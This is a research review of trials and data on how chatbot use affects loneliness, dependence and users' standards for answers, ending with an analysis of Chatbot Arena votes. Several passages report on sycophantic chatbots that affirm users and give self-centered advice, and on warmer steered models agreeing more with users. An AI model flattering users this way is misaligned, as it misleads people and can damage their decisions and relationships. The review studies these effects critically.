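Two participants in the same condition might start out equally lonely. One goes through a breakup in the second week, starts talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a night, and is lonelier by the end of the month. The other continues at five minutes a day and is as lonely as before. Across many such pairs, a regression would associate heavier use with greater loneliness, even if the breakups caused both. Adjusting for initial loneliness would not help, because the two participants in each pair started out equal. If participants start out with different levels of loneliness, adjustment removes only part of the difference, because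 eight questions measure loneliness imperfectly.

When the research came out, Cathy Mengying Fang, the trial's lead author, similarly warned against concluding from the findings that more use is necessarily harmful (MIT Media Lab, *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*). But the trial cannot rule out harm either. Twenty minutes a night with a chatbot might well replace a phone call to a friend.

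When participants choose how much to use an assistant, researchers sometimes estimate the effect of usage from something random that influences it. If voice led people to talk for longer than text did, for example, researchers might use the assigned mode to estimate how the extra minutes affected loneliness. This would work only if the mode affected loneliness through the minutes alone, but voice also changes what the conversation is like, which could affect loneliness directly. A more reliable design would randomly assign the time itself, such as five minutes a day for half the participants and thirty for the other half. Researchers would then compare the two groups as assigned, including people who ignored the instruction, because they may differ from those who followed it.

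Letting participants choose how much they use the assistant would be an even bigger problem in a study of standards. People who are easily satisfied have more reason to keep using an assistant than people who find its answers unacceptable. Heavy users could therefore have lower standards than light users even if using an assistant never changed anyone's standards. The bias can also go the other way. A user who questions every answer spends more time with the assistant than one who accepts the first reply, so some of the heaviest users may have the highest standards.

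### No group without a chatbot, and a late first measurement

Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the fall in average loneliness came from using one. People may join such a study when they feel unusually lonely, and many would feel better a month later anyway. A new daily routine or the feeling of taking part in something might also help. A comparison group that did something else for five minutes a day, such as writing in a diary, would have experienced most of these influences without a chatbot.

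For the same reason, the later result does not show that ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness or dependence. If typing to it and talking to it both raised dependence by half a point, comparing them would show no difference. In a trial of standards, people in a group without an assistant would have none of their own to rate, but they could rate the same saved answers as everyone else. Their ratings would show how much people's judgments change over a month just because they have done the rating task before.

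A separate problem is that the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, perhaps because it is hard to ask people how dependent they are on a chatbot they have not started using. Any change during that week is already part of the starting score, so a regression that adjusts for this score can remove some of the effect it is meant to estimate. For example, if the engaging voice had made people more dependent within days and their scores had then stayed level, their week 4 scores would have been no higher than their starting scores predicted.

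Thresholds could change just as early. In the adaptation-level example, half of the fall in the bookkeeper's threshold happens in the first week, so researchers who first measured it after that week would miss that half. In a trial of standards, they can avoid this by measuring thresholds before participants start using the assistant, because saved answers, unlike questions about dependence, make sense to someone who has never used it.

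### OpenAI's analysis of ordinary use

Alongside the trial, OpenAI studied how people used ChatGPT outside any experiment. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) describes a search of more than 4 million conversations for affective cues, which are signs of emotional engagement. OpenAI automated the search to protect users' privacy. It also surveyed over 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken version, for three months.

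Most of the users studied had fairly neutral or task-oriented conversations, but affective cues were frequent among a small group of very heavy users. In both the platform data and the trial, the heaviest use, such as the top tenth, was associated with signs of emotional dependence and with lower perceived socialization.

This agreement makes it less likely that the association was peculiar to the trial's volunteers. It doesn't show whether the usage or the outcome came first, because users on the platform also chose how much to use ChatGPT.

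The usage data cover three months, which is longer than the trial, but they can't show whether standards changed, because rising use is as ambiguous as rising satisfaction. OpenAI could also have updated the model during those months. The surveys would help more if the same people judged the same answers at the beginning and the end.

The search for affective cues suggests a way to study users' standards in existing logs. A similar program could look for signs that users check answers, such as a request for a source, a correction, or an instruction to try again. The researchers have already run automated analysis on the trial's own 31,857 conversations, about 32 per participant.

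### What the trial recorded about standards

The preregistered questions were about the four psychosocial outcomes, and none concerned satisfaction, expectations or the quality of answers. At the end of the four weeks, participants filled in additional questionnaires with scales for satisfaction, trust and the quality of the conversation.

One satisfaction score per person cannot show a change. If the bookkeeper gives her assistant a 4 at the end of a month, nobody can tell whether she would have given it a 3 or a 5 at the start. Scales completed at the end also did not record what people had expected before their first session, which matters in expectation-confirmation theory.

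Researchers can still compare the conditions. If people who spoke with the engaging voice were more satisfied at the end than people who typed, the voice probably caused the difference, provided that similar people dropped out of both groups. But the comparison would not show how the voice caused it. Rereading a typed answer is easier than recalling a spoken one, so voice users could miss more mistakes without becoming less demanding.

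The conversation-quality scale measures perceived quality, not audited quality. Trust is harder to interpret. In the later abstract, Fang and colleagues report that people with more trust in the chatbot, and more social attraction to it, had higher emotional dependence and problematic use. A trusting person might accept answers too readily, or might have tested the chatbot on familiar subjects and found it reliable. The trust scale does not measure how often the chatbot was right, so it cannot show whether the trust was deserved. Because the scale came at the end, dependence could have increased trust as well as the reverse.

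### What a reanalysis could add

The message logs offer the best opportunity to audit answer quality after the fact. Independent judges could score a sample of ChatGPT's answers from weeks 1 and 4 without knowing the week or the participant's condition. They could also compare scores across conditions to check whether a more satisfied group had received better answers.

The non-personal conversations would suit this best, because judges can check a claim about the history of technology but would struggle to agree on the best reply to someone describing what they are grateful for. The daily prompts also help, because people given the same prompt would have had fairly similar conversations. Because the researchers set the tasks, participants had less freedom to drift toward easier requests over the month, as the bookkeeper might.

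Judges could also look for ordinary factual errors and how participants responded to them. If people challenged fewer errors of the same kind in week 4 than in week 1, they might have become less demanding or less attentive, but the logs would not show which. The evidence would probably also be thin. If conversations were evenly spread across the conditions, about a third of them, or some 10,600, would be non-personal. If 5% of those contained a clear error, there would be only around 130 errors a week. Many participants would have lacked the knowledge to notice them, and others would have noticed but let them pass because nothing depended on the answer. The logs also omit any checking outside ChatGPT, such as a web search.

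Researchers could also use the repeated loneliness questionnaire to test for reconceptualization, one of the three kinds of response shift. Someone who has come to enjoy nightly conversations with ChatGPT might start to count them as companionship, and so report less loneliness without seeing anyone more often. Researchers could use a structural equation model to check whether the eight items still measured the same thing in week 4. The groups for each way of talking average 327 people, above the rule of thumb of 200 for such a model, but the nine separate conditions are too small. Even if the meaning of the loneliness scores had changed, researchers still wouldn't know whether people had become less demanding about answers.

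The trial lacks three measurements that no reanalysis could recover. Participants did not rate the same set of answers before and after the month, so there is no direct record of how their judgments changed. The researchers planted no errors, so they cannot compare how well participants told good answers from bad ones at the start and end. They also measured satisfaction only at the end, so there is no measured change in satisfaction that even a complete audit of the logs could help explain.

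## Other randomized trials lasting days to months

Other researchers have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot for days, weeks or months, or to stop using one. Most of these trials, like the OpenAI and MIT trial, were designed to study loneliness, mood or attachment. In some, participants also rated the chatbot after every conversation, so the data show how satisfaction changes with use.

### What the researchers randomized

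Three trials compared chatbots that behaved differently. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how warmly a chatbot treated its users. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed whatever users thought, with a neutral one and one that challenged them. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people sought advice about their relationships from an ordinary chatbot, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that had a summary of their answers to a long survey.

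Other teams compared a chatbot with a different activity or with nothing. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned people to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games. At the University of British Columbia (UBC), students texted a chatbot, texted a fellow student or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave students a well-being app called Flourish or put them on a waiting list. The longest trial, published in *JAMA Network Open* and summarized in Yesil's *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026), gave new and expectant mothers either a chatbot or a monthly children's book for a year.

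In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day.

| Trial | People | Duration | Comparison | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, daily use | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Five levels of warmth | 90% |
| Kirk and colleagues, single use | 1,506 | One session, survey a month later | Five levels of warmth | 87% |
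| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Neutral AI, challenging AI, no AI | 84% with AI, 90% without |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 analyzed | 5 days | Chatbot without personalization | 90% of those who started |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | One day without AI | 86% after two weeks off, 74% after one day off |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | 85% |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | Texting a student, journal | Not given |
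| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | 6 weeks | Waiting list | About 72% |
| Mothers' trial (Yesil) | 400 | 12 months | Monthly children's book | Not given |

The figure for the Flourish trial is an estimate. The week 6 comparison of the two groups has 346 degrees of freedom, which implies that about 350 of the 486 students answered that week's survey.

Dropout is much less of a worry with completion rates of 85% or 90% than in the OpenAI and MIT trial, which only 39% of enrolled participants finished. These rates also show that people will keep up a daily task for a month if researchers pay them. Guingrich and Graziano, for example, paid a base of $110, added weekly bonuses, and checked time-stamped screenshots of each day's session.

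### A dose of warmth

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control the warmth of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the model's internal numerical representation of text at one layer to push its behavior in a chosen direction. They trained the vector on pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply was meant to build a relationship, for instance through humor, displays of emotion or claims of personal experience, and the other was formal and distant.

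They then multiplied the vector by a dose, λ, of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which made five groups of about 400 people. The model was coldest at −1, behaved as usual at 0, and was warmest at 1. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, some about personal and emotional topics and others about UK policy. After each conversation they rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful it had been.

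Steering suits a study of changing standards because it keeps the model's manner the same for the whole month. When the researchers asked models to change their style halfway through simulated conversations, steered models hardly changed, while the warmth scores of models given only written instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. Within the trial's range of doses, scores on most standard tests of ability stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's, so the groups' chatbots differed much more in manner than in ability. Sycophancy was an exception, because warmer versions agreed with users more.

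Over the month, people rated the warm versions (λ above 0) an average of 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0), and ratings peaked at moderate levels of warmth. The warm versions' advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, which was the last session. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the lost advantage came from rising ratings of the cold versions.

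A single-session test of the two manners would have overestimated the advantage at the end of the month almost threefold. Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically train models on this kind of short-term preference.

People got used to the warmth, but it made no clear difference to how helpful they found the chatbot. The warm versions scored only 0.22 points higher on helpfulness than the cold ones on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the gap did not change significantly over the month. The helpfulness scale was evidently sensitive enough to detect change, since ratings of emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to political ones.

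### Did people expect less of the cold versions?

Participants' growing liking for the cold versions looks like what adaptation-level theory predicts. According to the theory, people judge a chatbot against what they are used to, so a colder one disappoints them at first and a warmer one delights them. Both reactions fade as their reference point shifts toward the chatbot they are using. The two sets of ratings should therefore move toward each other, as they did.

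If this explained the whole change, the data would also give the speed of adjustment. For a gap of 11 points to shrink to about 4 in 19 steps, the reference point would have to close about 5% of the remaining gap each session, halving it every 13 or 14 sessions. This is far slower than the 50% per step in Frederick and Loewenstein's illustration, and a one-week trial would capture only a small part of the adjustment. But Kirk and colleagues fitted straight lines to the ratings, so their slopes can't show whether the change slowed over time, as the theory implies.

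Participants could have produced the same rise by learning, without lowering their standards. They chose their topics from a menu of 25 and may have learned which ones suited a formal chatbot. They may also have come to value a chatbot that flattered them less, or learned to ask questions that got more interesting replies.

The helpfulness ratings are evidence against the broadest version of each explanation. If users of the cold versions had become less demanding about everything, or had learned to get much better answers, they should also have rated those versions as increasingly helpful compared with the warm ones. Narrower versions of both explanations remain possible, because people may have adapted only to the tone, or learned only to enjoy it. The comparison also could not have detected a fall in standards that was equal in all the groups, since that would leave the gap between them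 unchanged.

The ratings alone cannot show whether participants lowered their standards, because each participant rated a new conversation every day and nobody rated the same saved conversations at the beginning and the end. In a preliminary study, Kirk and colleagues had asked 297 people to rate saved conversations at different doses. Participants in the main trial could have rated a few of these before the first session and again in week 4. If people with a cold chatbot had lowered their standard for engagement, their ratings of the same conversations would have risen relative to those of people with a warm chatbot.

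Before the trial, participants described their ideal assistant, including how warm and how human it should be. These descriptions still allow a partial test of adaptation. If participants adapt, those who wanted the most warmth should be the most disappointed with a cold version at first, and their opinion of it should then improve the most.

The 1,506 people who used the chatbot only once gave no second engagement rating to compare with those of repeat users. Kirk and colleagues also ran this group as a separate study and did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so differences between one session and a month of sessions are associations. A future trial could randomly assign people to daily use or to two sessions, one at the start of the month and one at the end. Ratings from the second session would show how much of the change comes from repeated use.

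### Liking and wanting

People keep using chatbots for reasons besides satisfaction. Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually occur together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that give less and less pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar split in chatbot users. They measured liking with the daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting by asking participants each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over.

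Sadness rose by an average of 1.92 points per week on a 100-point scale, and more steeply with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. People's sense of being understood by the chatbot fell by 1.70 points per week. Those who had used a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a cold one. Using a warm version for a month had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

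At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to their chatbot. Participants received a fixed wage, so they earned nothing extra for staying, but 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of use as after a single session, though that comparison was not randomized.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23.0% of participants, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants overall and liking fell in 41.1%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two changes were unrelated. The pattern was therefore less common than chance would produce, which means that liking and wanting mostly moved together. The comparison between the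 groups is better evidence, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

Because of this distinction, continued use is a poor measure of acceptance in a study of standards. The bookkeeper might open her assistant every morning because writing letters without it has come to feel like a chore, even though she thinks less of its drafts than she did at first. A company that counted only her visits would conclude that she was happy with it.

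### Rising ratings and impossible suggestions

In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful over the five days. Both ratings rose by about 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point from the first day to the fifth, and personalization did not significantly affect either increase. Participants also reported being more ready to follow the chatbot's advice, but they did not find its responses any more appropriate.

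The flat appropriateness ratings are some evidence against a general fall in standards, which should have raised all of the ratings. They are weak evidence if most participants found the responses appropriate from the start, leaving little room for an increase. The rise in usefulness ratings might also come from the daily topics, which are listed from describing an ideal relationship to planning a difficult conversation. If participants took them in that order, the chatbot may have seemed more useful because the later tasks were more practical.

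After the fifth session, participants did a task that comes closer to measuring acceptance. They listed unusual uses for a paper clip and could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router. The researchers had classed the other ten as impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a Wi-Fi signal. The researchers counted how many impossible suggestions each person copied into their answer.

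Personalization had no detectable effect on how many impossible suggestions people accepted. On average, people whose chatbot had remembered them accepted 0.12 more than users of the ordinary chatbot, and those whose chatbot had the survey summary accepted 0.17 more. The standard errors were 0.20, so a true difference much larger than half a suggestion is unlikely. The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more from the plausible list, but Akbulut and colleagues did not correct that result for the number of comparisons they made.

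This doesn't show whether five days of chatbot use changed what people would accept, because participants did the task only once and all of them had used a chatbot all week. To find an effect, the researchers would have needed to give the task on the first day as well, or to include people who had not used the chatbot.

The count may also reflect things other than low standards. The researchers told participants that they would earn 10 cents for each plausible use, up to 20 uses, and another $2 if all 20 were plausible, although everyone eventually received the full $4. As far as participants knew, a wrong suggestion could cost them only the $2 bonus, which also required ten good ideas of their own. Anyone who did not expect to earn the bonus had no reason to leave out a doubtful suggestion. Some of the "impossible" uses are also debatable. The list includes replacing a compass needle, which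 a magnetized steel paper clip can do, so a participant who accepted that suggestion may have known more than those who rejected it.

### Higher standards for human company

Using an AI can also change what people expect from each other. Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss personal problems with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. At the end, people who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

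If satisfaction is roughly perceived quality minus the standard people hold, and people are seeing the same friends as much as before, then a fall in satisfaction suggests that the standard has risen. Adaptation-level theory offers an explanation. The sycophantic chatbot, which always understands, became part of the experience people judged their friends against, so less attentive friends compared badly. Similarly, winning the lottery seems to have made ordinary pleasures duller for the winners in Brickman's study.

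A shorter experiment by the same researchers fits this account. In it, 592 people had one conversation with a chatbot about a personal problem, then predicted how discussing the same problem with someone close to them would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

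But people's social lives may also have become worse. Ibrahim and colleagues chose problems in which the participant was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic chatbot gave more self-centered advice than the other versions did, and its users reported stronger intentions to follow it. If they did, they may have spent the same amount of time with their friends but argued more. Their satisfaction would then have fallen without any change in their standards.

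In a separate study of 1,099 people, the researchers tested whether a sycophantic chatbot makes people think worse of those they are in conflict with. The chatbot did not lead participants to blame the other person more, but the study covered only a single conversation, and three weeks of agreement might have a different effect.

The result is also less secure than a main finding because social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though the researchers had registered it in advance. The trial compared two chatbots, so the result could partly reflect a benefit of the neutral one.

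### Does the mediation analysis show a raised standard?

Ibrahim and colleagues support their explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. The variable they used was the gap between how well people felt understood by other humans and by the chatbot. Humans were ahead of the neutral chatbot by 0.56 points, but ahead of the sycophantic one by only 0.13. The researchers estimate that this narrower gap accounts for 0.079 points, or 41%, of the fall in satisfaction. Once they controlled for the gap, the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that people's satisfaction fell because the chatbot came close to making them feel as understood as the humans in their lives did.

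About 0.11 points of the 0.19-point total effect, more than half, is unexplained. This remainder is not significant, but that does not mean it is zero.

A more serious problem is that the researchers randomized the chatbot but not the gap. The gap also includes how well people feel understood by other humans, which is very close to satisfaction with human company. Someone who has just fallen out with a friend will feel less understood and less satisfied, whatever chatbot they use.

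An invented example shows how this can produce an apparent mediation effect. Suppose that:

- each extra point of feeling understood by humans adds 0.4 points to social satisfaction;
- feeling understood by the chatbot has no effect on social satisfaction at all;
- the two feelings are unrelated and vary equally from person to person;
- the sycophantic chatbot narrows the gap by 0.43 points, entirely because people feel better understood by it.

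Half of the variation in the gap then comes from the human side and half from the chatbot side. A regression on the gap alone averages the effects of the two sides and associates each point of the gap with 0.2 points of satisfaction. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.43 gives an indirect effect of 0.086 points, close to the 0.079 that Ibrahim and colleagues report, even though feeling understood by the chatbot has no effect on satisfaction in this example.

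The example shows that their estimate would be much the same if their explanation were wrong, but it does not prove that the explanation is wrong. In their analysis, feeling understood by the chatbot did not by itself explain the fall in satisfaction, which is consistent with either explanation.

Anchoring vignettes would test this more directly. Before and after the three weeks, all participants could watch the same short recordings of a friend responding to someone's problem and rate how understanding the friend was. If users of the sycophantic chatbot rated the recordings more harshly the second time, their standards for people would have risen. If their ratings stayed the same but they became less satisfied with their own friends, it would be more likely that those friendships had changed.

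Akbulut and colleagues found something similar after five days. People who used the ordinary chatbot or the one with a memory became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had the survey summary did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the decline may have had another cause, such as five days of thinking about difficult relationships.

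### Taking the assistant away

Trials that introduce people to an assistant provide little evidence about people who have already adjusted to one. Zhao and colleagues therefore recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

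Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and saw more people in person. Some reported asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The benefit was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but not for those who used it more each day.

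Satisfaction with social interactions also rose, by 0.14 standard deviations, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The direction matches the finding on sycophantic AI, since people with less exposure to a chatbot were happier with human company. But they also had more human company, so their satisfaction could have risen without any change in their standards.

The design Zhao and colleagues used could be applied to standards for AI answers, which they did not study. Suppose the bookkeeper has used her assistant daily for two years, and her threshold has settled at a low level. Continued daily use would reveal nothing. If she stops for two weeks and asks a careful colleague to check her tax summaries, her reference point may rise, and she would then rate a set of saved answers more strictly than before the break. Ratings from people who stopped for only one day would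 show how much of that change came from doing the rating task twice.

Taking a break from an assistant does not simply reverse the effects of starting to use one. Two weeks of writing every letter herself might make the bookkeeper grateful for a mediocre draft, and so lower her threshold for accepting one. Her habits may also outlast the break, as the follow-up results on loneliness suggest. It would be sensible to collect a third set of ratings after people go back to their assistants, to see whether the change reverses.

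The Stanford trial also had weaknesses. It only admitted people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who valued it most. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for stopping, while the one-day group could earn $5.71. The smaller bonus may be why more of the one-day group dropped out. Of the two-week participants who finished, only 81% complied fully, so the results probably understate the effect of a complete break.

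Participants also used the live version of ChatGPT between May and July 2026. If OpenAI had updated it during those two weeks, only the one-day group would have got used to the new version. In a study of standards, this could make the groups' ratings differ for reasons unrelated to the break, so both groups should rate saved answers rather than live ones.

### Feeling helped and being helped

In several trials of companion chatbots, people's impressions differed from their measured outcomes. In the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano detected no overall difference in loneliness or social health between people who used the chatbot and people who played word games. Yet participants who saw Replika as more human believed more strongly that it had helped their relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. Seeing Replika as more human was not linked to scores on a separate 18-item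 questionnaire about social health. Both measures are self-reports, but people judged the chatbot's effect on them only when rating their relationships, and those judgments seem to depend heavily on how they see the chatbot.

The UBC students who texted a chatbot designed to act as an ideal supportive friend reported less negative mood than those who kept a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely, even though the chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners. After the study, students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by those with the chatbot. The immediate improvement in mood was therefore a poor predictor of both the longer-term benefit and what people chose to continue.

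The year-long trial did not find that access to a chatbot reduced mothers' anxiety or depression. The difference in anxiety was 0.10 points on a 21-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.96. Mothers who used the chatbot more slept longer but were more anxious. Yesil notes that anxious mothers may have asked it more questions. The results for heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial have the same problem, and a longer study does not solve it.

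The chatbot was probably Rosie, since Veeva lists a trial of Rosie with the same planned size, the same entry criteria and a children's book for the comparison group. In *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, a three-month pilot with 29 women, Rosie used its own knowledge base to answer questions. Such a tool has a narrower job than a general assistant, and people may expect quite different things from it.

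The Flourish trial had more favorable results. After six weeks, students given the app reported more positive feelings than students on the waiting list, with an effect size of 0.33, and their loneliness fell slightly faster. The app had no significant effect on depression or anxiety. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and another holds shares in it. The app also encouraged students to do things with other people, which may explain some of the benefit.

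The choice of comparison group may also matter. Students on a waiting list know they are missing out and get none of the attention that comes with a new app. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the effect. A journal, a word game or a monthly book gives the comparison group something to do or look forward to. In a trial of user standards, giving people without an assistant a similar activity would help make both groups equally willing to rate saved answers carefully at the end.

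### Which models people used

The trials that held a named model fixed used models from 2024. Kirk and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B between April and June 2025, and Ibrahim and colleagues used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o for experiments in early 2026. The students given Flourish used it in the fall of 2024, and the mothers' trial began enrolling in October 2023. Participants in the Stanford trial had been using much newer models, but they did not use them during the trial or rate the models' answers.

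Findings about an assistant's manner may apply fairly well to newer models. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth, and the average rose by almost a point per year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as the study's own model at a dose of 0.28, well inside the range they tested. Findings about users' standards for accuracy are less likely to apply, because someone who encounters an error once a month may adapt very differently from someone who encounters one every day.

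## Votes on unchanged models: evidence from Chatbot Arena

None of these trials had people judge the same saved answers at the beginning and the end. The closest substitute comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare language models. Many of its models stayed the same for months while visitors kept voting on them. Chen and colleagues used these votes to test whether voters' standards change, and found that they rose.

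### How Arena works

An Arena visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for one of the answers, a tie, or "both are bad", and the site then reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to apply the same grading scale.

"Both are bad" is nevertheless an absolute judgment. In the verdict model from the first section, a visitor chooses it when even the better answer is below their threshold. Suppose the bookkeeper asks Arena a question about tax rules and judges the two answers to be a 6 and a 5. She rejects both if her threshold is 7 but votes for the better one if it is 6.

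Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 blind votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs drawn from 106 frozen models. Because frozen models don't change, if visitors reject both models in the same pair more often in December than in May, the cause must be a change in the visitors, in their prompts, or in how companies ran the models and the site.

### Harsher verdicts on the same pairs

Arena kept adding better models, so the overall share of rejections could fall even if everyone's standards stayed the same. The researchers therefore compared each pair only with itself, using the regression

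BothBad = α + β · months + e

BothBad is 1 if the visitor rejected both answers and 0 otherwise. Each pair has its own baseline α, called a pair fixed effect, and β is the average monthly change within pairs.

The share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). In 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. A comparison without a regression also shows a rise. Visitors judged fourteen pairs of models at least 50 times each in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

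The long-run rise was probably a little slower than the main estimate. Month-by-month estimates show rejections 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. Most pairs were on the site only briefly, so the researchers had to combine many short, overlapping periods to estimate the trend. Among the few pairs that visitors judged over at least six months, rejections rose by 1.10 points a month.

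Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of all votes that were rejections went from 19.4% to 20.6%, so that share alone does not show the progress made in those 15 months.

### Other explanations for the rise

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in ways that should remove the trend if something other than the judges had caused it.

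| Votes compared | Change in rejections per month (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | +1.71 | 0.18 |
| Adjusted for the content of prompts | +1.63 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up | +1.30 | 0.17 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | +1.41 | 0.20 |
| Models with stable answer length | +1.16 | 0.16 |
| Between changes to the voting page | +1.03 | 0.31 |
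| Same voter over time | +1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter, same pair | +2.30 | 0.68 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | +1.25 | 0.13 |

Harder prompts are the most plausible rival explanation. As AI improves, people may ask more of it, so a model from 2023 would fail more often. The public log doesn't contain the prompts, but LMSYS, the organization that ran Arena, had a language model tag each one for features such as complexity and domain knowledge. Adjusting for these tags, the prompt's language, and whether it involved code or math hardly changed the trend.

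Tags are crude, though, and might not distinguish a request to summarize a tax rule from a request to apply it to a client with income in two countries. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how much unrecorded features of prompts would have to matter to explain the whole trend. If a complete description of the prompts could explain only slightly more of the variation in votes than the recorded features do, the unrecorded features would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones. If it could explain 10% of the variation, they would have to matter only 2.7 times as much. That is not far-fetched, and nobody can read the prompts to check, so harder prompts could account for some of the rise.

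The other checks are more reassuring. New background instructions for a frozen model would often change the length of its answers, but rejections also rose for models whose answers stayed the same length. Arena's developers changed the voting page's code 56 times, and rejections rose between those changes too.

### Returning voters and newcomers

Rejections could rise without anyone becoming stricter if Arena's later visitors were more skeptical than its early ones. Comparing each voter's earlier and later votes avoids this problem. Among the 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. The rise was 2.30 points when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, although this estimate is less precise because it uses only 11,642 votes.

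Newcomers became harsher too. On the same pair of models, a first recorded vote in August 2024 was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than one in May 2023. Newcomers may have brought higher standards from using AI elsewhere. Later newcomers may also have been different kinds of people from earlier ones.

Each "voter" here is a network address. Colleagues in an office may share one, and an experienced voter whose address changes looks like a newcomer. Experienced voters reject more answers, so counting some of them as newcomers could make newcomers seem harsher than they are. But the gap between addresses with at least ten earlier votes and the rest was only 2.56 points in the same month, so this misclassification probably explains only part of the newcomers' 11.6-point rise. Shared addresses are a problem for the comparisons within voters, because when staff change, votes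 from different people could look like one person's judgments changing.

### Did voters lose the ability to tell answers apart?

The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties hardly changed. Chen and colleagues then looked at decisive votes, their term for votes that picked a winner. They rated each model's strength from its results against all its opponents and counted how often the stronger model won. In 2024 it won 66.5% of these votes, with no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). Over the same months, rejections of the same pairs rose by about 14 points.

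If voters became worse at telling better answers from worse ones (lower discrimination), they would choose winners more randomly, and the stronger model's share would move toward 50%. The 95% confidence interval allows a fall of at most 1.9 points during 2024. Making about 12% of decisive votes random would cause a fall of that size, so a much larger loss of discrimination is unlikely. In the terms of signal detection theory, the voters' criterion seems to have moved while their discrimination stayed about the same. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, however, reported in *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (2026) that users had stopped distinguishing better answers from worse ones.

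Careless voting is also an unlikely explanation. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) notes that Arena attracts people with free access to models but gives them no explicit incentive to vote carefully. Visitors who clicked at random would pull the stronger model's share toward 50%, just as a reduced ability to tell the models apart would. Visitors who always pressed "both are bad" would not have this effect, but it is unclear why that habit would have spread steadily for more than a year.

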